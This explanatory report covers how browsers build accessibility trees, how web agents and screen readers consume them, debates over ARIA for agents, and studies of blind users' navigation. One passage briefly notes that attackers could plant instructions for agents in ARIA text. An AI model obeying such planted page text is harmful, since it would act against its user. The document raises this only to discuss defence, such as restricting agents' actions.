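# What research on assistive technology shows about building web pages for AI agents

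## How a page reaches a screen reader and a web agent

A screen reader is a program that speaks a web page aloud, or sends it to a braille display, and lets a blind person move around the page by keyboard. A web agent is a language model that operates a browser in a loop. It receives the page, chooses an action such as a click, and receives the result. Both often work from the accessibility tree, a text model of the page that the browser builds. The tree lists the page's headings, links, buttons and form fields, with a name for each, and leaves out almost everything about how they look.

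Screen readers have relied on the accessibility tree for about two decades. Agents started using it later, mostly because a compact text description of a page also suits a language model. Because both use the tree, people ask whether the long experience of building pages for blind users shows how to build pages that agents can read without misreading them or going off task. Much of the answer depends on where a name in the tree comes from, what the browser leaves out, and what happens to the tree before it reaches the model.

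### From HTML to the accessibility tree

A page starts as HTML, text in which tags such as `<h1>` and `<button>` mark what each piece of content is. The browser parses that text into the document object model (DOM), a tree of objects in memory with one object for each element, attribute and stretch of text. Scripts can then add, change or delete objects. The browser uses the DOM to draw the picture on the screen and to build the accessibility tree.

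The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, treats the DOM and the accessibility tree as parallel structures. Under its *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.2* (2023), an element gets an entry in the accessibility tree if it may fire an event that matters to assistive technology, or if it has a property or relationship that assistive technology needs. *Accessibility tree*, a page on MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, lists four properties for each entry: its role (the kind of thing it is, such as a button), its name (what to call it, such as "Read more"), its state (its present condition, such as checked or disabled), and its description (any longer explanation).

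The browser passes all this to the operating system's accessibility API, a set of calls that screen readers and other programs use to inspect and operate what is on the screen. Under W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026), the draft of the next version, the browser also sends a notification whenever a state changes, so that a screen reader can announce that a menu has opened, for example. When a user activates a link, the screen reader sends the "click" back through the API, and the browser has to fire the matching events in the page's scripts, as web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* explains.

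### Roles, landmarks and headings

For most elements the browser finds the role by looking it up. W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2023) contains the lookup table, and a few rows cover most of what matters on an ordinary page:

| Markup | Role in the tree |
|---|---|
| `<button>` | button |
| `<a>` with a link address | link |
| `<a>` without one | generic |
| `<h1>` to `<h6>` | heading, with its level |
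| `<input type="text">` | textbox |
| `<nav>`, `<main>`, `<search>` | navigation, main, search |
| `<section>` | region if it has a name, otherwise generic |
| `<div>`, `<span>` | generic |

"Generic" means that the browser has no information to pass on about what an element is. Using `div` and `span` for layout is harmless, but developers also use them to build custom buttons and menus, which causes problems. Semantic HTML means using the element designed for the purpose.

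The right HTML element provides behaviour as well as a role. The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a "Post Comment" button, which the browser makes focusable by keyboard. Once the developer attaches an action, users can trigger it with a click, a tap, the space or enter key, or a voice command. A `div` with a click script doesn't respond to the keyboard unless the developer writes more code.

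Some roles, called landmarks, mark whole regions of a page, such as the main content, the navigation, the search area and the banner at the top. A screen-reader user can jump straight to any of them. The browser treats a `<header>` as a banner only at the top level of the page, and as generic inside an article. A `<form>` becomes a landmark only if it has a name. Headings mark smaller sections within the page. Each has a level from 1 to 6, and together they form an outline.

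### Where a name comes from

A role without a name is not much use on a page with thirty buttons. The browser computes the accessible name by a fixed procedure, which W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026) spells out. Leaving aside some special cases, the browser tries these sources in order and stops at the first that yields text:

1. `aria-labelledby`, an attribute that points to other elements whose text should serve as the name.
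2. `aria-label`, an attribute that contains the name itself.
3. The native label: a `<label>` element for a form field, the `alt` text for an image.
4. The element's own content, where the role allows it. The text inside a button or link becomes its name.
5. The `title` attribute, which browsers show as a tooltip.

A text field has no content of its own that could serve as its name, so W3C gives it a slightly different list: the two ARIA attributes, then the label, the title, and finally the placeholder, which is the hint shown inside an empty field. If none of these provides a name, the field has none.

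Faulkner (2015), an editor of the mapping specification at the time, wrote on a W3C mailing list that the placeholder was included as a repair mechanism for fields with no better source of a name. Avila (2022) pointed out on another W3C list that a placeholder is meant to give a hint and that not all software supports it as a name. Avila therefore judged it an unsafe way to satisfy the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for checking whether pages are accessible. A hint can also make a poor name. For example, a postcode field with the placeholder "e.g. 90210" and no label enters the tree under the name "e.g. 90210".

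### What the browser leaves out

An element styled with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` disappears from both the screen and the accessibility tree. The attribute `aria-hidden="true"` removes an element from the tree only, so sighted users still see it.

W3C does not count text as hidden if it is fully transparent, beyond the edge of the screen, or covered by something else. Such text stays in the tree and can supply the name of a visible element. A developer can also return properly hidden text to the tree as an element's name by pointing `aria-labelledby` at it. There are legitimate reasons to do this, such as giving blind users a label they need that would clutter the design. Still, the tree can include text that the screen doesn't show and omit text that it does, and the procedure doesn't check one against the other.

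### ARIA

ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) is a set of attributes that includes `aria-label`, `aria-hidden` and `role`, which replaces an element's built-in role. It exists because HTML has no way to express some controls and states, such as a collapsible tree or the pressed state of a toggle button.

ARIA changes what the browser reports about an element, but not how the element behaves. W3C's *ARIA in HTML* (2026) gives the example of a link with `aria-disabled="true"`, which appears in the accessibility tree as disabled but still works when clicked. Browsers don't check for such mismatches, and W3C doesn't require them to verify that an element with the role of checkbox behaves like one. Similarly, a developer who writes `<div role="button">` still has to add the keyboard behaviour. W3C therefore advises using the native element wherever one exists, such as an `<h1>` instead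 of a `div` with a heading role.

### The agent's loop

Web agents vary, but *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a representative design. At each step, software around the model gives it the task, the page's address, the accessibility tree, and a screenshot with a unique mark on every element that the agent can operate. The model replies with one of six actions: click, type, scroll, go back, run a web search, or stop and give an answer. The software carries out the action and returns the resulting page. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a step limit, which was 30 in one set of the paper's experiments.

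Pages take up a lot of room in a model's input, so Shen and colleagues kept only the three most recent observations and the full list of past actions. By the tenth step, the model no longer has the page it received at the fifth.

The browser notifies a screen reader when something on the page changes, whereas this kind of agent gets a series of snapshots. The model therefore misses any message that appears and vanishes between two snapshots.

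The agent's input need not be a tree. There are four common choices.

**HTML.** The software can pass the page's markup to the model mostly unchanged. Few do this on large pages, because the markup can be very long. In *Building Browser Agents*, an account of running a commercial browser agent for a year, Vardanyan (2025) describes one text field, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML, most of them nested boxes and styling hooks.

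**The accessibility tree.** The same field and its heading produced two entries in the tree. The field's entry began `textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question"`. The name came from the heading above the field, which the field's `aria-labelledby` attribute pointed to. The heading ended in an asterisk with the `aria-label` "Required question", so those words replaced the asterisk in the name. The grey hint "Your answer" had `aria-hidden` set, so it did not appear in the tree.

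An agent's model may receive a **screenshot** of the page and have to work out where to click. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents on six platforms, uses screenshots as the standard input because every platform can provide them, whereas accessibility trees can be incomplete or missing. Some web applications also draw their whole interface on a canvas, a blank area that scripts paint on. Google Sheets and Figma work largely this way, and the accessibility tree can't list the individual cells or shapes drawn on a canvas.

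Some agents use a mixture of screenshots and page structure. For example, the model in *Thinking vs. Doing* receives a screenshot with numbered elements. It selects one by number, such as "element 5", and the software finds the matching object on the page.

It is not always clear which of these a given product uses. *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026), a trade-press article in Search Engine Journal, reports that Microsoft's Playwright MCP gives the model the accessibility tree, while OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent works mainly from screenshots. The article also quotes OpenAI's guidance that its ChatGPT Atlas browser uses ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages. But when Vardanyan tried Atlas in October 2025, it struggled with small calendar cells, as a screenshot agent would. A system that combines the two methods could fit both accounts, but OpenAI has not published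 enough to show whether Atlas does.

### One name, several trees

Other software nearly always sits between the browser's accessibility tree and the model, so "the agent reads the accessibility tree" is shorthand. Two widely used examples are Playwright MCP and Chrome DevTools MCP. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting tools to language models.) According to Vardanyan, they request entries from the browser and write each one as text with its role, label, description and focus state. They also give each element a reference so the model can reply with something like "type into 39". Playwright's version is an indented outline in YAML, a plain-text format.

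Every such tool involves choices about what to keep, including whether to show stacking order. Vardanyan warns that the agent may click on things behind a dialog if the text doesn't show that the dialog is on top of the page. A tool might also keep only the elements with an interactive role, or cut long pages short. The model doesn't receive anything the tool drops, however good the page's markup was.

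Screen readers do not all receive the same tree. W3C's mappings present the `<summary>` element, the clickable heading of a collapsible block, as a button to Windows screen readers, a toggle button to Linux ones and a "disclosure triangle" to Apple's. These differences are small compared with what agent software does to the tree. But they mean that a finding about one tool's version of the tree may not hold for another's, and that a page that works well in a screen reader may still not work well for agents.

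### A worked example

Consider a small shop page, with its markup cut to the essentials:

```html
<header>
  <a href="/">Lumen Lamps</a>
  <input type="text" class="search">
</header>
<a class="ad" href="/go?id=81">Smart bulbs, 70% off</a>
<main>
  <h1>Arc desk lamp</h1>
  <p>$49, in stock</p>
  <div class="btn" onclick="buy()">Buy</div>
</main>
<dialog open aria-label="Cookies">
  <p>We use cookies.</p>
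  <button>Accept all</button>
  <button>Reject</button>
</dialog>
```

On the screen, a magnifying glass sits inside the text field, the advertisement has a coloured background with a small "Ad" badge painted into it, and "Buy" looks like any other orange button. The cookie dialog floats over the middle of the page and covers "Buy". The accessibility tree, written out the way an agent's software might do it, looks like this:

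```
document "Arc desk lamp"
  banner
    link "Lumen Lamps"
    textbox
  link "Smart bulbs, 70% off"
  main
    heading "Arc desk lamp" level=1
    paragraph: $49, in stock
    generic: Buy
  dialog "Cookies"
    paragraph: We use cookies.
    button "Accept all"
    button "Reject"
```

Much of this works for both. A screen-reader user can jump to the main landmark or the heading and hear the product's name and price within seconds, and an agent that reads the page as text gets the same facts in a few words.

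The search box is a textbox with no name. A blind user learns that it accepts text but not what the text is for. An agent working from the accessibility tree can guess that it is for searching, since a lone text field in a shop's banner usually is, but it would have the same evidence if the field were a newsletter sign-up. The magnifying glass shows the field's purpose only to those who have the screenshot. A `<label>` would make it clear to everyone, and even a placeholder reading "Search" would give the field a usable name.

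The advertisement appears in the tree as an ordinary link just before the main content. The tree doesn't include the badge, which is part of a picture, or the class name `ad`, which is only in the HTML. A blind user or an agent that reads the tree can therefore distinguish the link from the shop's own offers only by its wording and its position outside the main landmark. An agent that uses screenshots can see the badge, and one that receives HTML can read the class name. Class names are not always this informative, though. Those in Vardanyan's form were machine-generated strings such as `whsOnd`.

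The dialog comes last in the tree because it comes last in the markup. Unless a script moves the keyboard focus into it, a screen-reader user who starts at the top of the page reaches it after everything else. The tree records that it is a dialog, but not that it covers the "Buy" button. If the developer had opened it with the browser's function for modal dialogs, the browser would have exposed it as modal, which signals that the rest of the page is currently unavailable. A screenshot agent, by contrast, can see the dialog but can't see the "Buy" button until it closes the dialog.

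"Buy" is a generic box containing a word, so it will not show up in a screen reader's list of buttons, and the Tab key skips it. A blind customer may read every line of the page and find no way to order the lamp. Whether an agent can click "Buy" depends on its software. If the tool gives references only to elements with interactive roles, the model receives the word "Buy" but has no way to click it. If the tool gives a reference to every element, the agent can send a mouse click to the box, and once the dialog is closed, the script will run as it would for a sighted customer.

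## Four answers to whether accessible pages suit agents

The lamp shop's unlabelled search box is a problem for both a blind customer and an agent, while its "Buy" box may stop the customer but not the agent. People who build pages and agents disagree about which case is more typical. Some browser and AI companies tell site owners that accessible pages are what agents need. Some accessibility specialists reply that the needs of agents and disabled people only partly overlap, and that markup written for agents can harm disabled people. A group of researchers wants agents to have a separate interface. Several developers build agents assuming that a capable model can handle any page.

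### "Accessible pages are what agents need"

In *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guide for site owners, Kulikowski and More write that many sites are "functionally broken for agents" because they rely on hover effects, shifting layouts and animation. They describe the accessibility tree as a "high-fidelity map" of a page's controls without the styling, but they expect agents to use other inputs too. Screenshots show size, colour and position, so an agent may treat a big Delete button with more caution than a small Help link, but images are slow and expensive to analyse. HTML shows which elements sit inside which, so an agent can infer that a "Buy Now" button belongs to the product around it. They say modern agents take a list of controls from the DOM and the accessibility tree, then check it against the rendered page.

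Most of their advice to developers is standard for accessibility: use `<button>` and `<a>` for things people can click, connect each `<label>` to its field, and keep the layout stable. They conclude that everything they suggest for agents also makes sites better for humans.

The same idea is behind a new set of automatic checks in Lighthouse, Chrome's tool for auditing pages. The reason given in Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* is that agents "rely on the accessibility tree as their primary data model". Lighthouse checks that every interactive element has a name, that roles are valid, and that no interactive element is missing from the tree. It also measures how much the layout moves, because an advertisement that loads late can shift a button after the agent has located it but before the agent clicks. Lighthouse reports how many checks a site passes, but gives no score out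 of 100 because the standards are still emerging.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), which announced the launch of its Atlas browser, similarly invited website owners to add "ARIA tags" so that ChatGPT's agent would work better on their sites. OpenAI's FAQ, *Publishers and Developers*, recommended adding descriptive roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, took this as a reminder that agents have a lot in common with assistive technology.

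The same defect often stops both agents and people who use assistive technology. Google's *Accessibility for agents* gives the example of a button with no label.

Another argument is economic, since site owners who never paid for accessibility may do so once their customers send agents to shop for them. Grenier (2026), in a W3C discussion of AI and the web, wrote that putting accessibility first is "also agent-first", and that several browser-automation projects had chosen the accessibility tree as their main input. Vardanyan gives two practical reasons for that choice. The tree covers the whole page in one request, so an agent can plan entries for several form fields without scrolling. Software can also restrict an agent's actions more easily when the agent picks a named button than when it clicks at coordinates.

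None of these guides reports a trial in which agents did better on accessible pages. But their publishers know what input their own agents receive, so their descriptions of it deserve some trust.

### "The overlap is partial, and ARIA for agents can harm people"

An accessibility consultant objected to OpenAI's advice within days. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, argued that the company had misunderstood ARIA, that developers should use it only as a fallback, and that sites with ARIA are generally less accessible than sites without it. That last point is a correlation, since complex sites may use more ARIA and also have more that can break. Roselli also regards the advice as a way for AI companies to take sites' content.

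Faulkner, who had explained the placeholder rule on the W3C list, writes in HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first* that OpenAI's wording could lead a developer to assume ChatGPT doesn't recognise native HTML at all. He looked for OpenAI guidance on HTML and found none, so he asked ChatGPT, and judged its answer a lot better than OpenAI's official one.

Kulikowski and More put native HTML first, so this criticism doesn't apply to their guide, but Roselli's larger worry about keyword stuffing does. People who work in search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of getting pages to rank well, have filled image alt text with keywords for decades. Roselli expects them to do the same to any ARIA attribute that accepts words, and has already seen it in `aria-label`.

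This is harmful because of how browsers compute names. Suppose the lamp shop used a real button for "Buy" and gave it the `aria-label` "Buy cheap LED desk lamp best price free delivery". This might not hurt an agent, but a blind customer would hear the whole label while a sighted customer would see only "Buy", because `aria-label` overrides the button's own text.

Roles can cause trouble too. A commenter on Roselli's post suggested that ARIA would help agents on shopping sites because it makes a clickable `div` recognisable as a button without anyone rewriting the HTML. Roselli thought this was why OpenAI had pointed developers to ARIA patterns. The role may be all that an agent sending mouse clicks needs, but a keyboard user still needs key handling, which ARIA doesn't supply.

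Kulikowski and More also don't mention the script that makes an element respond to keys. Where a developer can't use native HTML, they recommend adding a role and a `tabindex`, an attribute that lets the Tab key reach the element. A developer who followed this advice exactly could build a button that works for an agent but not for a keyboard user.

OpenAI had not changed the wording of its advice by July 2026, when its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. Its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. OpenAI's launch post now carries a notice that Atlas is deprecated, but still includes the advice that website owners can add ARIA tags.

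In June 2026 Roselli quoted the claim about the accessibility tree from Google's Lighthouse and predicted that misuse of ARIA would keep rising. Roselli compared agents to delivery robots that clog sidewalks and get in the way of wheelchair users. Later that month, Google's *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (2026) repeated the claim after a new sentence: "Accessibility is for humans first." Google did not say whether criticism had prompted the addition, and its technical advice stayed the same.

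### "Agents should have an interface of their own"

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, think that pages made for people are the wrong starting point for agents. A screenshot leaves out anything the page isn't currently showing, such as the options in a closed drop-down menu. The DOM usually contains those options, but it also contains a lot of code needed only to draw the page. Lù and colleagues note that a DOM can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At $2 per million tokens, reading a million-token DOM at each step of a 20-step task would cost about $40.

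That figure is for the full DOM. The accessibility tree is much shorter, although Gupta, Wolters and colleagues point out in *MolmoWeb* that it can still take tens of thousands of tokens per page. At 30,000 tokens a step, the same task would cost $1.20, so cost alone is a weak reason to give up on the tree.

The argument from stability is better. A site's developers may rewrite its code in a new framework, which can change everything a text-reading agent receives while the page looks the same to people. Or they may redesign the page's appearance without changing the code, which creates the same problem for an agent that reads screenshots. Lù and colleagues doubt that developers will solve the problem, because their main job is to serve humans.

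Lù and colleagues also argue that interfaces made for agents could be safer. An agent that operates a page made for people can do most of what its user can do, including spending money or deleting the account. An interface made for agents could offer fewer actions and require the user's confirmation for destructive ones. Lù and colleagues deliberately present no prototype, so their case rests on argument. Others have begun work in this direction. For example, WebMCP, a proposed standard described by Google (2026), lets a site declare its functions to agents.

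Some people worry that separate versions will let site owners avoid fixing the pages that humans use. Search Engine Journal's *Google On Using Markdown For AI SEO* quotes Stephanie Walter's complaint that some sites now offer a text version for language models but still lack proper headings and landmarks for screen-reader users. John Mueller, who advises site owners for Google Search, replied that a properly made website works for agents and "above all, for actual people". He called a separate "agent-friendly" version "technical debt" that its owner would have to redo several times. These objections apply most clearly to duplicate text pages. They are weaker against an interface with its own actions and permissions, because improving the page would not provide those.

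### "Capable models will cope"

In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It wrote that developers had until then made tools to fit the model, and that "now, we can make the model fit the tools". Claude was meant to use existing software as a person would. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* describes a small agent built on the same principle. The agent predicts where to click by looking at the page, without using an accessibility tree.

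Gupta and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), give fuller reasons for building their agent, MolmoWeb, to work only from screenshots. People use the web by sight, so an agent that does the same is easier to interpret. DOM-based descriptions vary between sites, can change with minor updates, and may be incomplete or misleading. A screenshot is also more compact. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of short web tasks, adds that a screenshot represents a modern page more faithfully than text does, because such pages use icons, widgets and canvas drawing.

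Ai2's *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that the larger of its two models completed 78.2% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that covers 15 popular websites. It also beat agents based on OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o that received both the accessibility tree and annotated screenshots. These results show that an agent can do well without reading any markup, but not that screenshots are the better input, because Ai2 trained its model specifically for browsing, while the GPT-4o agents relied on prompting.

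Markup also contributed to MolmoWeb's training. Much of the training data came from agents that read accessibility trees, and Gupta and colleagues used the names and roles in those trees to generate millions of examples that taught the model where to click.

A capable model might also be able to make sense of messy code. *Read More, Think More* (2026) finds that stronger models make better use of detailed HTML than weaker ones. In Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Questions Need For LLM-Only Markdown Pages*, Mueller points out that language models have read normal web pages from the beginning and presumably have no problem with HTML. However, pages that depend on scripts still seem hard for many systems.

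Google's guide to generative AI in search similarly tells site owners that they don't need perfectly semantic HTML, because Google can understand the web as it is. It refers them to the agent-friendly guide only if agents matter to their business and they have "extra time". But this advice is mostly about search, where a system only has to understand the page. An agent also has to operate the page, and however well its model understands a button, it can't press it if its software provides no way to do so.

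These developers' approach implies that markup will matter less to agents each year if models keep improving, though they don't predict that it will stop mattering.

### Where the four answers part

The same organization can give more than one of the four answers. Google, for example, has advised site owners to build accessible pages, to try WebMCP, and not to worry about perfect code. Its Lighthouse tool also checks for an llms.txt file, a summary of the site for language models, though Google Search doesn't use that file.

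The answers also concern different things. Roselli's dispute with OpenAI is about the quality of a page's markup, while Ai2's argument is about the form of input an agent receives. Lù and colleagues want a new form of input and limits on what the agent can do. An agent's success with screenshots is therefore weak evidence about whether better markup helps agents that read the tree.

Seven questions divide them. Not everyone has addressed all seven, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

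1. Do headings, landmarks and labels work for blind users? Kulikowski and More assume that they do. Roselli expects native HTML to help and careless ARIA to hurt. The answer matters much less to Ai2 or to Lù and colleagues, who don't want agents to depend on these conventions.

2. Are the accessibility trees of real sites correct? Google's advice works best if most are, or if agents give owners a reason to fix them. Roselli predicts that they will get worse as owners add ARIA for agents. Gupta and colleagues expect enough gaps and errors to make page structure a poor foundation.

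3. Does better markup make agents succeed more often? Google and OpenAI predict that it does. Roselli could accept this and still object, since some markup may help agents without helping people. If capable models cope, the gain should be small for the strongest models and shrink with each generation.

4. Is the accessibility tree the best input? Kulikowski and More favour combining it with the DOM and a screenshot, and Vardanyan would use vision mainly where the structure is missing or misleading. Ai2 expects screenshots alone to be enough. Lù and colleagues predict that a representation designed for agents would beat them all.

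5. Does the tree make agents harder to distract? It should if it removes visual noise, as Kulikowski and More write. But the lamp shop's tree kept the advertisement and lost the badge that identified it, and labels full of keywords would add more irrelevant text. On the view that capable models will cope, the strength of the model should matter more than the input.

6. Can an agent trust the tree? The advice from Google and OpenAI relies on owners describing their pages honestly. Roselli predicts that many won't, and also raises the possibility that attackers could plant instructions for agents in ARIA. Ai2's reasoning favours screenshots, because the agent then receives what the user would see. Lù and colleagues would limit the damage by restricting the agent's access and actions.

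7. Does a separate interface do better? Lù and colleagues predict more reliable agents, lower costs and fewer dangerous actions. Mueller's reply to Walter implies that owners will end up maintaining a second version that they have to keep rebuilding. If capable models can already use ordinary pages well, the improvement may be too small to justify the work.

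## How blind users find their way through cluttered pages

A sighted shopper who opens a lamp shop's page sees the price, the advertisement and the cookie dialog at a glance, and can ignore the last two. A screen reader reads out one item at a time, so a blind shopper has to hear at least the start of each item before deciding to skip it. Headings, landmarks and labels help blind shoppers find what they want faster. This markup mostly works for blind users, as people who recommend it for agents usually assume, but blind users rely on some of it far more than the rest.

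### Headings first, landmarks last

The best figures on what people prefer come from WebAIM, an accessibility organisation based at Utah State University, which has surveyed screen-reader users eleven times since 2009. One question asks what they are most likely to do first when looking for information on a long page. The answers in WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #7 Results* (2017), *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024) and *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) are much alike:

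| First move on a long page | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the headings | 67.5% | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| Use the Find command | 14.4% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Read through the page | 7.3% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| Go through the links | 6.8% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Go through the landmarks | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.4% |

In the common Windows screen readers, pressing H jumps to the next heading, so a visitor to the lamp shop lands on "Arc desk lamp" without hearing the logo, the unlabeled search box or the advertisement. Users can also search the page's text with Find, as in any browser. Find needs no markup, but the user has to guess a word that the page contains.

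About twenty times as many respondents try headings first as try landmarks first, though developers often assume landmarks are the main tool. Landmarks are more common as a secondary tool. In 2026, 28.3% of respondents used them often or whenever a page had them, while 39% used them seldom or never. Frequent use fell with each survey from 43.8% in 2014 to 25.6% in WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #9 Results* (2021), and has since risen and fallen again.

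WebAIM has suggested that the long decline in landmark use is due either to many pages lacking landmarks or using them wrongly, or to improvements in other ways of moving around. Survey answers can't show which explanation is right. One user quoted in HeydonWorks' *Responses To The Screen Reader Strategy Survey* described reading a new site with the down arrow, using headings on a site visited before, and using a landmark only on a very familiar site where it would lead straight to the right place. If others do the same, landmarks mostly help people who already know what they contain.

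Skip links, which sit at the top of a page and jump past the navigation to the main content, have a similar record. In its first survey, in January 2009, WebAIM found that 38% of respondents used them often or whenever they were available. In the 2017 survey, the latest with easily comparable published figures, the share was about 32%, and 40% of respondents used them seldom or never.

In WebAIM's 2017 survey, 54.9% of respondents without disabilities said they used skip links frequently, compared with 29.6% of those with disabilities. The respondents without disabilities were mostly people who test websites, so testers may overrate skip links because they use them more than the people they are meant for. Skip links do also help sighted people who can't use a mouse.

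*WebinSitu* (Bigham, Cavender and colleagues, 2007) suggests that skip links may get little use because screen readers offer other ways to jump. The study recorded the browsing of 10 blind and 10 sighted people for a week, down to individual key presses. Many users also miss the link when the screen reader speaks it, according to Manian, a web developer, who recommended the wording "Skip to main content" because it is easier to make out.

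In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 67.8% of respondents said they go to headings first when looking for information, but this probably overstates the share among screen-reader users in general. WebAIM doesn't control who answers its surveys, and 57.8% of respondents rated themselves advanced users. Of these advanced users, 72.1% start with headings, compared with 41.4% of beginners, who are 2.7 times as likely as advanced users to use Find. The figures for beginners are rough because only 60 took part. The question also covers only finding information, so someone who wants to fill in a form or press "Buy" may start differently.

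### Whether heading markup saves time

The classic experiment on headings, *Experimental Evaluation of Usability and Accessibility of Heading Elements* (Watanabe, 2007), compared websites that looked identical. Some used HTML heading elements, while others used ordinary text styled to look like headings. People completed tasks faster on the sites with HTML headings.

According to a later account of the experiment, headings also saved sighted participants time, presumably because their browsers let them move by heading too. The time saved was not significantly greater for blind participants, perhaps because they used other screen-reader commands when the headings were missing. The benefit depended on having software that can move by heading and knowing how to use it.

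Most agents have no command for jumping to the next heading. An agent that reads the accessibility tree usually receives the headings along with everything between them. A heading can help the agent's model work out what a passage is about, but the model still has to process the rest of the page.

### What bad pages cost

In *Determining the Impact of Computer Frustration on the Mood of Blind Users*, Lazar, Feng and Allen (2006) asked 100 blind people to browse for at least two hours, doing tasks they chose themselves. Participants filled in a diary form whenever something frustrated them. The sessions ran from September 2004 to May 2005.

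A 2007 paper reported time diaries from 100 blind users, who lost an average of 30.4% of their time to frustrating situations. The most common cause was a page layout that made the screen reader's output confusing, followed by conflicts between the screen reader and other software, then badly designed or unlabelled forms, then pictures without alt text. Participants tended to keep trying rather than give up.

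More recent diaries also show large losses of time. For the American Foundation for the Blind's *Lost Time and Frustration*, 20 blind and low-vision adults in the United States recorded the barriers they met over ten days in late 2023. They spent 55% of their task time dealing with barriers, so a job that would take a sighted person 45 minutes took them 100 minutes. They solved or worked around the problem alone in 47% of cases. One participant couldn't use the city and date fields on an airline's website, so she phoned the airline, waited on hold for two hours and spent another hour booking the flight.

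The American Foundation for the Blind chose participants who used both websites and mobile apps every day, and their diaries also covered documents such as PDFs. The earlier study covered only browsing. Given these differences, the 55% and the 30.4% don't show that the web got worse.

*Analysis of Navigability of Web Applications for Improving Blind Usability* (2007) measured clutter more directly, by estimating how long a blind shopper would need to reach the search results on 30 large shopping sites in the United States, Britain and Japan. Only four sites took 20 seconds or less, and 21 took more than 40. The Japanese sites averaged 178 seconds.

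Better markup can make cluttered pages easier to navigate, and so can putting less on them. In a Japanese experiment, screen-reader users found information faster and with less mental effort on sites that had fewer links on the front page and more content one level down. Sighted users showed a similar pattern.

Screen-reader users find several other problems worse than clutter, however. When WebAIM asked them in 2024 to choose their three most problematic items from a list of 12, "too many links or navigation items" came ninth, just below missing or improper headings. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, came first by a wide margin, followed by menus and dialogs that don't behave as expected, links or buttons that don't make sense, and screens that change unexpectedly. All four problems can occur on a page with perfect headings.

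### Different people, different routes

*More than Meets the Eye* (Borodin, Bigham and colleagues, 2010) draws on several user studies to describe strategies used by experienced screen-reader users. These users speed up the speech, jump by heading, call up lists of links and other elements, and search for keywords. They also share their methods with one another.

On a page with no useful structure, some blind users listen to everything in order. Others risk missing content by skipping a set number of lines, listening, and skipping again until something sounds relevant.

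In *Identifying Behavioral Strategies of Visually Impaired Users*, Lunn, Harper and Bechhofer (2011) observed 11 people at Henshaws Society for Blind People, a British charity, to learn how they coped with inaccessible pages. The researchers wanted to use the results to design software that rewrites such pages automatically. Vigo and Harper (2013) identified coping tactics such as clicking impulsively, exploring, redoing a step and giving up.

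Screen-reader users differ in the navigation techniques they use. In *Information Wayfinding of Screen Reader Users*, Jordan, Van Hyning and colleagues (2024) object to treating them as one group and describe five invented but typical users. One of them, Adah, moves quickly by heading and shortcut, reads from a braille display, and benefits a great deal from good headings. Beatriz is competent but relies mainly on the Tab key and the list of links, and so needs links whose names make sense out of context. Charles tends to read from top to bottom, struggles with complex pages, and needs a short page in a sensible order.

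In *An exploratory study of screen-reader users navigating the web*, the four participants used widely varying techniques, and the more experienced were not necessarily better at finding information, though four people are too few to establish a rule. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #8 Results* (2019), 70% of respondents described their screen reader settings as somewhat or very customised.

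### The same 60 tasks with and without sight

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of blind and sighted computer use. ("A11y" is short for accessibility, and a CUA is a computer-use agent, which can operate other programs as well as a browser.) The researchers recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows laptops. The blind and low-vision participants had used screen readers for an average of 14 years and connected remotely to the researchers' laptops. Each task ended when the participant finished it or after about eight minutes.

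Only 12 of the tasks were in the web category, such as finding a 10-inch frying pan on Walmart's site and adding it to the cart. The others mostly involved documents, system settings, media files, or moving material between applications.

The sighted group completed 99.1% of the tasks and took 92 seconds on average. The blind and low-vision group completed 84.6% (the paper also gives this figure as 85% and 86.9%) and took 211 seconds. The gap in completion rates was smaller on web tasks, with the sighted group completing all of them and the blind and low-vision group 92.7%. It was widest on tasks that spanned several applications, of which the blind and low-vision group completed 65.6%. No one in that group managed to record a chosen area of the screen, which required unfamiliar keyboard shortcuts, while all eight sighted participants did it by dragging the mouse.

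The blind and low-vision participants did not use a mouse. They pressed 179 keys per task on average, and 72% of those presses were Tab or an arrow key, so they spent most of their effort reaching controls rather than using them.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues distinguish "walking" (stepping through elements with Tab and the arrow keys) from "chunk-jumping" (using shortcuts to skip over larger units or go straight to a target). Some participants also navigated with application menus and the Windows key.

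Jumping doesn't always save time. On one web task, a participant who used search shortcuts needed 64 actions and 237 seconds, while one who walked needed 77 actions and only 77 seconds. The first spent longer confirming each step. On another task, logging in to Target's website, walking was much slower. One participant who mostly walked took 479 actions and 701 seconds, while another got to the login page quickly and finished in 297 seconds. The group had only eight people, so these differences may reflect the individuals as much as their methods.

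### An agent without a mouse

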